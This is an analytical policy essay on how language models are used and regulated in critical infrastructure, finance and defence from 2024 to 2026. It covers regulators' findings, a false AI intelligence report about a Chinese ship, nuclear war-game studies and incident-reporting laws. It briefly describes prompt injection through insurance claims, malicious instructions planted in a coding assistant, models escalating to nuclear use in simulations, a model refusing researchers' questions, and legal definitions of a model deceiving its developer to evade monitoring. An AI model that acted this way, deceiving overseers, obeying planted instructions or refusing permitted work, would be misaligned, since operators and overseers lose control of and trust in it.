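A control loop measures something, compares it with a target, adjusts a machine and measures again, without waiting for a person. A controller at a waterworks might read the chlorine level and open a dosing valve slightly. No reliable public count exists of language models running control loops, but they appear to be very rare. The best evidence is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on December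 3, 2025.

The agencies divide an industrial site into levels, from the sensors and motors at level 0 to the corporate offices at levels 4 and 5. They place predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly in the offices, where they may work on data copied out of the plant. Some level 1 controllers run AI, but the agencies' examples are all small, pre-trained predictive models, not language models. They detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

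A control loop may have to respond within a strict time limit, which an AI system may miss. A language model may also give a false answer, and because developers usually build in some randomness, it could give two different answers to the same reading. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, where safety means preventing physical harm to people or property.

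That advice is voluntary, and it allows other uses, such as having a language model summarise maintenance records. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the system has no persistent connection into the network. Where AI influences the machinery, they recommend keeping a person in the loop and having predefined thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

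Advice from a model is hard to separate from a decision. If a tired engineer accepts a model's recommended chlorine dose without checking it, the engineer has formally made the safety decision, but in practice the model's recommendation determined the dose.

### What operators gain

AI has real benefits in some uses, but the evidence for them is weaker than the enthusiasm suggests. In a Lloyds survey of more than 100 senior leaders at British financial institutions, 59 per cent said AI had improved productivity, up from 32 per cent in 2024, according to FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges* (2026). But in a PwC survey of more than 1,000 executives at American financial firms, 77 per cent said most of their AI investments were producing no measurable return, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026).

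Both results can be true, because a tool may save an analyst an hour a day without the firm earning more, employing fewer analysts or measuring the time saved. In the Cambridge survey, 76 per cent of respondents at large institutions found the value of AI hard to measure, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. All of these results are executives' opinions, and executives who have just bought an expensive system have reason to view it favourably. A comparison of similar teams with and without the tool would be stronger evidence.

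Better figures are available for fraud detection. The US Treasury credited improved processes, including machine learning, with preventing and recovering more than $4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection among the benefits for consumers, and an FCA official has put the annual cost of financial crime to Britain at roughly £15 billion. The Treasury's result supports using machine learning to score payments, but it provides little evidence on whether a language model should process loan applications.

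CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI, and to set targets in advance. In their fictional example, a company wants a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, cuts downtime by 25 per cent and reduces maintenance costs by 15 per cent. A company that buys a tool because its competitors have one may never find out whether it works, but with targets like these it can tell when to abandon the tool.

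On present evidence, the benefits justify using language models to draft code and do routine office work, provided that someone can easily catch the errors. Where an error could injure someone or cut off a customer's access to money, an executive's impression of higher productivity is not enough to justify using them. But Australia's financial supervisor warns that firms that refuse AI altogether may fall behind, and some firms already use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

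### How ordinary use goes wrong

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of the largest ones, and on April 30, 2026 it reported its findings in a letter to the whole industry. APRA (2026) found firms trialling or introducing AI in software engineering, insurance claims, loan applications, fraud prevention and customer service. It also found that firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology". Boards were relying too heavily on suppliers' presentations, and many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge them.

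In the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage, but it threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that managed the risks badly. The complaints from APRA and other regulators describe several ways an ordinary deployment can fail.

A language model produces likely text, which can be false. Suppose an engineer asks for the maximum safe pressure of a pump whose manual the model has never seen, and the model gives a figure that would suit a similar pump. If the engineer sets the alarm at that figure and it is too high for this pump, the pressure can pass the safe limit without triggering the alarm. This can happen without an attack or a software crash. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against something independent, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. This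 works for a pump but is harder for a bank employee with a summary of a 90-page contract, because the only independent check is to read the contract.

Prompt injection, in which text contains hidden instructions to a model, can reach an insurer through an ordinary claim because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's text as one stream of words. An employee may notice an odd recommendation from an agent that can only advise, but an agent that can pay claims may already have sent the money. APRA lists prompt injection among the common attacks, and it found that firms' access controls had not adjusted to non-human users.

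Attackers can also plant instructions in the product itself. In July 2025 someone exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and inserted malicious instructions into the official version of its extension, which had 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. This was a near miss, and every company that used the tool had reason to want to know about it.

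A supplier can change a model without its customers noticing. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 old loan applications in January and approves it for sorting new ones. In March the supplier updates the model. The bank's software sends the same instructions as before, but the new version responds differently to one phrase and refers fewer doubtful applications to a human underwriter. Everything still appears to work, but the bank is now using a version it has not tested, and the first sign of trouble may be a rise in bad loans a year later.

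The bank could rerun its test after every update, but only if it knows about each one. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on model updates, audit rights or incident notification. British firms have a similar problem. 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they built themselves, while 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81 per cent of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contractual arrangements, according to The Legal 500.

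A model can also get worse without any update, when conditions change from those reflected in its training data. Engineers call this drift. For example, a model trained on a factory's old process may become less accurate when the process changes. APRA found that few firms monitored their models continuously for such problems, and that many relied on occasional checks of samples, which are poorly suited to systems whose behaviour varies.

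Human approval is the main safeguard in most of the uses described above, and people are not very good at it. A review of 74 studies across health care, aviation and the military, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that human oversight gets worse when an automated system offers an answer. Because the answer is usually right, an employee who has approved many correct drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

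Frequent false alarms cause a different kind of inattention. Suppose a utility has 200 generators, of which two will fail next month. A model flags both, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 198 healthy ones, or about ten, so ten of its 12 alarms are false. A maintenance crew that finds no fault in five out of six inspections may start to delay them. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a simple accuracy figure can hide this ratio.

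Operators also lose skills they don't use. Someone who hasn't run a plant by hand for three years may be unable to take over when the AI fails, which makes a manual fallback less useful than it looks on paper. APRA wants credible fallbacks wherever AI supports a critical operation. For a plant, that would include regular practice in running it by hand.

These failures also make each other worse. An unannounced update may increase false outputs just as staff have learned to trust the model. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a related point from the Cambridge survey, that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

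### One fault, many operators

A failure that is usually manageable at one bank may not be if it happens at ten banks on the same morning. The likelihood of simultaneous failures depends on what the banks share.

If ten operators each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17. If all ten use the same model and a single fault in it causes every failure, the chance is 2 per cent, or once in 50 years on average.

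Real systems fall between these extremes. Each operator has some faults of its own, such as a badly written instruction or a broken database, and some that it shares with others. The table keeps every operator's total risk at 2 per cent a year and changes only how much of it comes from a fault that hits all ten.

| Yearly chance of a shared fault | Chance that at least one operator fails | Chance that all ten fail |
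|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | About 1 in 10^17 |
| 0.1% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% (no other faults) | 2% | 2% |

Even a small shared risk accounts for almost all of the chance that all ten operators fail together. At 0.1 per cent a year, it makes that outcome roughly 100 trillion times more likely than it would be if their failures were independent. No single operator would notice the difference, since its own risk is 2 per cent in every row, and neither would a supervisor who examined the ten one at a time. Common dependency can even make the system look safer, because most years pass without any failure.

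Fallbacks reduce the chance that all ten operators stop much more than the chance that at least five do. In the case with a 2 per cent shared fault, if each operator has an even chance of carrying on by other means, the chance that all ten stop falls to about 1 in 51,000 a year, while the chance that at least five stop is still about 1.2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the fallbacks are independent. If all ten switch to a second model that runs in the same data centre as the first, an outage there may still stop them all.

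The British survey suggests that such overlaps are common. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of model access for 54 per cent. Firms called many of the cloud relationships highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving a provider. APRA likewise found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested a substitute.

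These percentages measure concentration, which is only part of the risk. A bank might use a popular model to tidy up meeting notes and lose nothing important when the model fails. Two banks might use different versions of a model, so that a faulty update reaches only one of them. But a firm can depend on a model without knowing it, because suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software. Changing supplier doesn't guarantee independence. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that the leading companies train their models on substantially overlapping data, so rival models may share some mistakes.

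A shared fault can also lie outside the model. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a bank that ran both its main and backup systems there could have lost both at once. APRA and ASIC, Australia's prudential and markets regulators, discussed this sort of contagion at nine meetings with more than 600 people from over 380 financial organisations. They advised firms to map the suppliers they share and to test how they would restore service and reconnect afterwards, according to Mondaq.

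Mapping suppliers has to happen above the level of the single firm, because a bank knows its own suppliers but probably not its competitors'. Incidents are also hard to diagnose from within one firm. A bank that sees an unusual rise in rejected loans might suspect its own data. Only someone who hears from several banks can see that they all use the same model and that the problem began the day it was updated. This is the best argument for collecting operators' reports in one place, and it applies equally to near misses and losses.

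### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

One way to address shared dependence on an AI supplier is to protect the supplier. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US president to designate AI as a critical sector, which would give the sector a lead agency and formal arrangements for sharing information about threats. The proposed sector includes companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver the service. The group also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

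The proposal relies on four tests that CISA has suggested for new sectors. The sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, and its disruption must be debilitating. Existing arrangements must be failing to manage its risks, and designation must bring benefits through better coordination.

The case for a lead agency is strongest on coordination. A bank regulator has no natural reason to talk to a hospital regulator about a faulty update to a model that both sectors use, and a lead agency could give them a place to do so. AI data centres and the power grid also depend on each other. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so a long blackout would stop them. If many disconnect from the grid at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise a region's power supply.

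It is less clear whether losing AI would be debilitating. Most AI agents in British finance still make recommendations to people, and a bank without its coding assistant would work more slowly but could still process payments. The answer could change quickly as firms give AI more authority, or as employees forget how to work without it. It may already be different for companies that have AI embedded in software they bought. The proposed sector is also very broad. A chip factory and a company that hosts chatbots face different dangers, so one set of standards would suit them badly.

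Some supporters of designation want it to stay light. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data security company Rubrik, argues in a commentary for SC Media that designation shouldn't become a "regulatory hammer" that slows the use of AI. He wants companies to assume that attackers will get in and to practise restoring their systems quickly. Rubrik sells recovery software and could benefit from this advice, but the Australian regulators give banks similar advice.

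Designation alone would leave much of the reporting problem unsolved, since the American system of critical sectors relies largely on voluntary cooperation. As a smaller step, each sector's regulator could ask operators which models support their essential services, who supplies those models and what happens if the models stop working. APRA already expects financial firms to list their AI uses and identify the suppliers behind them. If regulators combined such lists across sectors, they would know whom to warn when one operator reported a fault in a shared model.

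## 2024 to 2026: language models in defence

Armed forces use many of the same language models as banks, but outsiders are far less likely to find out where. The public learns about these uses mostly from contracts, court cases, company announcements and anonymous officials.

### How the models got in

In May 2024 Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret American networks, though the product still needed approval for classified work (Fortune, 2024). The next month Anthropic said it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American developers signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The combined maximum is $800 million.

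About six months after these contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gave ordinary staff access to AI. It helps with research, formatting documents and analysing video or images, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. In January 2026 Hegseth published an "AI Acceleration Strategy", which aimed to make AI available to roughly three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification, and to remove bureaucratic barriers to experiments. The White House published a fact sheet, *AI in the National Security Enterprise*, in June, which The National Law Review also describes as an effort to speed up adoption.

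Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had been the only model authorised for classified settings until early that year. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies, including Google and xAI but not Anthropic, in its classified systems. Having more suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, provided that its staff can switch between them in practice.

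NATO is also an OpenAI customer. The company says it gives the alliance's communications agency access to advanced cybersecurity models, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both the text the models read and the text they wrote. Token use is a poor guide to results, because an agent checking software may read the same files dozens of times and still find nothing.

### What they do

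Much of the advertised use is office work, including budgets, logistics and drafting. Claude's reported uses also include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. People can discover mistakes more quickly in some of these uses than in others.

Cyber defence has the best evidence because engineers can test whether a reported weakness is real, whereas an intelligence analyst usually can't check what a model says is inside a ship. According to OpenAI, a November 2026 report from ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own cyber team, includes a review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. That result covers only the flaws they assessed, and the work was civilian, but military defenders can check a model's findings in the same way.

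There is less evidence about use in combat. The CBS News report *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said American forces had used Claude in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon didn't explain how. Another CBS News report, *How the military is using AI in war*, describes an internal memo that hinted at uses in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The hint doesn't make clear whether use in nuclear weapons means summarising maintenance records or something much more alarming.

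Militaries also use AI other than language models for targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows possible targets as dots on a map, and an officer can click on one to get its coordinates. Every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber) now has the system, according to an author interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment. When a strike goes wrong, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model, the data or the people using them were at fault.

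A strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026 killed more than 150 people, and many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who said people were at fault. The Decoder reported that the military had used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one as a school. These accounts are compatible, because software that selects targets quickly will also spread errors quickly if nobody corrects outdated entries in the database.

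### From a ship's manifest to aircraft in the air

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

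Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's reporting on the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with intercepted communications from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already flying when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

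CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Four sources described the preparations, but all were anonymous. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. It told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and that it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

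The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the standard format makes a model's answer look as if a trained analyst has already checked it, while the same answer in a chat window looks like a draft. Officials apparently discovered AI's part in the report only when they examined it closely, so most readers had no obvious reason to question it.

Two reports can also agree because they repeat the same mistake. Suppose a commander will act only if two reports agree, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 per cent. If two analysts have rewritten the same chatbot answer, the chance is 5 per cent, 20 times as high, and the commander can't tell the difference. Nobody has reported that this happened with the Chinese ship, but it could happen whenever a finding is passed on without a record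 of its source.

Some evidence suggests that analysts will not reliably catch such errors. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at Wharton found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned that in a crisis, an analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues think is all-knowing. It also said that AI could help officials consider more options, though assessing the extra options takes time.

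One of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story. Others said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it. These accounts don't include a count of errors or of reports, so they can't show whether analysts with AI make more mistakes than analysts without it. The agencies could find out by giving both groups the same old cases with known answers and comparing the results.

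A simple precaution is to attach the model's name and version, the analyst's question and the original sources to every AI-assisted finding. The next reader could then check a source, such as a manifest, instead of relying on a summary of it.

### What simulated crises can predict

Researchers have also tested what models do when they make the decisions themselves. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in simulation games. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The study scored the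 severity of the countries' actions, so it doesn't give a single escalation rate.

These models are now old, but the problem has persisted in more capable ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for battlefield targets, in 20 of them (95 per cent).

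The 95 per cent figure describes those games and is not an estimate of the risk in a real crisis. The designer of a game decides how the crisis starts, what each side can do and what counts as success. A model asked to play a leader in a nuclear confrontation may continue the story as novels and strategy books often do, and its choices kill no one. A real military would also put officers, lawyers and politicians between the model and the weapon, and nothing in the public record suggests that the Pentagon has given a language model the power to launch a nuclear weapon.

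Unpredictability can be useful in a war game. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution and co-wrote the 2024 study, told Tech Brew (2024) that she was often more interested in her outlier players, because Vladimir Putin isn't like most of the people who take part. A chatbot playing a foreign power can help diplomats find their blind spots, but the same unpredictability would be a serious fault in a system that advises a president.

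The simulations also leave out the failure that CNN reported. In the ship case, the chatbot gave a false fact to people who then based a fairly reasonable plan on it, so the danger didn't depend on the chatbot recommending an attack. A game in which every model receives an accurate description of the crisis can't measure that risk. A better test would give models and analysts incomplete manifests, conflicting intercepts and old maps, and record how often a false finding reaches the commander.

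### Rules on testing and human judgement

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for certain autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

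A rule about weapons would not have required anyone to test whether an analyst's chatbot could read a cargo manifest. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was broader. A framework issued with it required agencies to assess and test "high-impact" uses of AI, and banned some uses. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, criticised that decision in a letter to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on out-of-date geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material doesn't independently establish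 either failure. That is a good reason for an investigation, because inspectors could see records that journalists can't.

Sources told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single set of standards for checking their output. One source said there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A general rule that a person must decide adds little protection if that person has five minutes, cannot see the original evidence and is given a report that looks complete.

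Verification also requires enough trained people. The Decoder cites Shanahan, a former military official, who said commands had no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If the military uses AI to make up for this shortage, it may also lack the specialists who would notice the AI's mistakes.

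### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a dispute over military uses of Claude became public. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

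On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he made the formal determination on March 3. The designation bars contractors from using Claude in their military work. American forces nevertheless kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which suggests that they could not replace it immediately.

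The Pentagon's strongest argument is that a commander who builds a plan around a model must be able to rely on it not to refuse a task halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be far broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, so the sides disagree about what the restrictions were as well as whether they were reasonable.

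Anthropic won in one court and lost in another because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under the first law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.

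The appeals court rejected Anthropic's claims that the designation violated its free speech and due process rights. It held that under the second law, the Pentagon's finding of a risk only had to be reasonable. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court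 still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that developers can't keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. At that point the request was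 still pending and the designation remained in force.

The Pentagon is entitled to buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, and by May it had several. The wider ban is harder to justify, and it weakens early reporting. A developer that tells a customer its model isn't reliable enough for some task is giving the kind of warning that regulators want. After this ruling, another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to keep such warnings vague. The effect would be smaller if the law clearly distinguished warning a customer about what a model can't do safely from refusing to let the customer use it.

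### Secrecy and liability

A civilian reporting system works only if people who know about a failure are free to describe it. On a classified network, the developer may be unable to see the question, the answer or the harm, and the analyst who can see all three may commit a crime by telling an outsider. A civilian AI regulator may have no staff with the necessary clearance. The ship incident happened in the spring, and the public heard about it in September only because people talked to CNN.

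The military has a sound reason for some of this secrecy. An enemy who read a detailed account of how a model misread a manifest would learn how to disguise a cargo, and might learn which communications the United States intercepts. The Pentagon cited operational security when it declined to discuss the case. Officials also argue that the United States must not fall behind China in military AI, so they would resist any reporting rule that slowed its use.

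But a report could omit the ship, the place and the intercepts and still be useful if it gave the model and version, the type of task, the mistake and how someone caught it. It would matter outside the military too, because the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN. A bank that uses the same model to read shipping documents would want to know that the model can report a dangerous cargo that doesn't exist. If even this summary would reveal too much, an inspector general with security clearance could keep the full report and count similar cases.

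Liability gives a defence contractor less reason to report than it would give an ordinary company. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision about a military helicopter, a manufacturer can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. Injured service members generally can't sue the government either, and the government can sometimes stop a case by showing that it would expose state secrets.

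The court's reasoning is a fair argument against simply abolishing this protection. The military sometimes accepts a dangerous design because it needs the capability, and a contractor shouldn't have to pay for the government's choice. If it did, it would raise its prices, and taxpayers would pay anyway. The third condition also encourages candour, since a contractor that hides a known danger can lose the protection.

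However, the condition covers only dangers that the contractor knows about. A developer that can't see how its model performs on a classified network may never learn of them, and has little legal reason to look. A contract could partly address this lack of information by requiring military users to report failures to the developer through a cleared channel, and requiring the developer to warn its other customers, with secret details removed, when the same fault could affect them. It is also unclear whether the defence fits a general-purpose model, because the Pentagon can't specify every answer a chatbot might give as precisely as it can specify the width of a helicopter's escape hatch.

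## 2025 to 2026: the first binding reporting duties

By the end of 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to report some AI incidents. Older, broader rules cover cyber incidents at power companies, banks and other operators. None of these laws does much to reduce the secrecy of military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The three state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

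### What developers must assess

The first duties took effect in the EU on August 2, 2025. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and can spread widely. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model while it is still in training.

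The Act doesn't explain how to test a model, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and, before releasing each model, send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

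The California Legislature followed with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned federal rule of 2024, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's technology department must advise every year on whether these definitions still fit frontier models, which partly answers the complaint that fixed compute thresholds go out of date.

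New York and Illinois copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

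Under that template, a large developer publishes a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the danger. When it releases a model, it also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary can come out on the day of release, so state officials may not see it before customers do.

The laws don't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Ortega's proposal to have developers write their own safety claims has the same weakness. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted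 documents. The audits should expose broken promises but may do less about vague ones. New York's legislators dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the final version of their law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

All three states' rules also cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This partly covers risks that schemes limited to released products miss. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

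### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

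The definition of catastrophic risk makes the second event very rare. It requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

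These laws might never require a developer to report an ordinary mistake by its model, however many people it killed. Suppose a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, doctors follow the recommendation, and 60 patients die. The developer would probably not have to report the deaths, because the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape human control.

The law also treats stolen weights strangely. If thieves copy a frontier model in March and use it to injure someone in September, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in September, after the state has lost six months in which it could have warned likely targets. The EU's code is better on this point because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

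Only the fourth event resembles a near miss, since it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. But it excludes most of what a regulator might want to know about. For example, Anthropic's fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police deceived the police, not the developer, and it would count only if it had also increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader in some ways. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims. Sixty deaths would qualify if a model's bad medical advice led to them, even indirectly. For critical infrastructure, however, the disruption must be "serious and irreversible", which is a demanding test because power companies can usually restore supply.

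The deadlines also start at different moments. California gives a developer 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If engineers have good evidence on Monday but finish their investigation a week later, the New York deadline passes on Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that the 15 days don't start until the investigation ends, which would let it delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

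All three states require notice to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This speeds up reporting but doesn't widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

### What operators must report

Operators' reporting duties mostly depend on the disruption to a service, whether or not AI was involved. Under NIS2, the EU directive for critical sectors, an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. In the early warning, the operator must say whether it suspects a malicious act, so accidents can also count as significant incidents.

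NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't. Reporting one is voluntary, so a water company whose engineer catches a dangerous chemical dose could tell the authorities but wouldn't have to.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must report a major computer-related incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which gives supervisors some of the information they need to find shared dependencies. But the register may not show which AI model runs inside a supplier's product.

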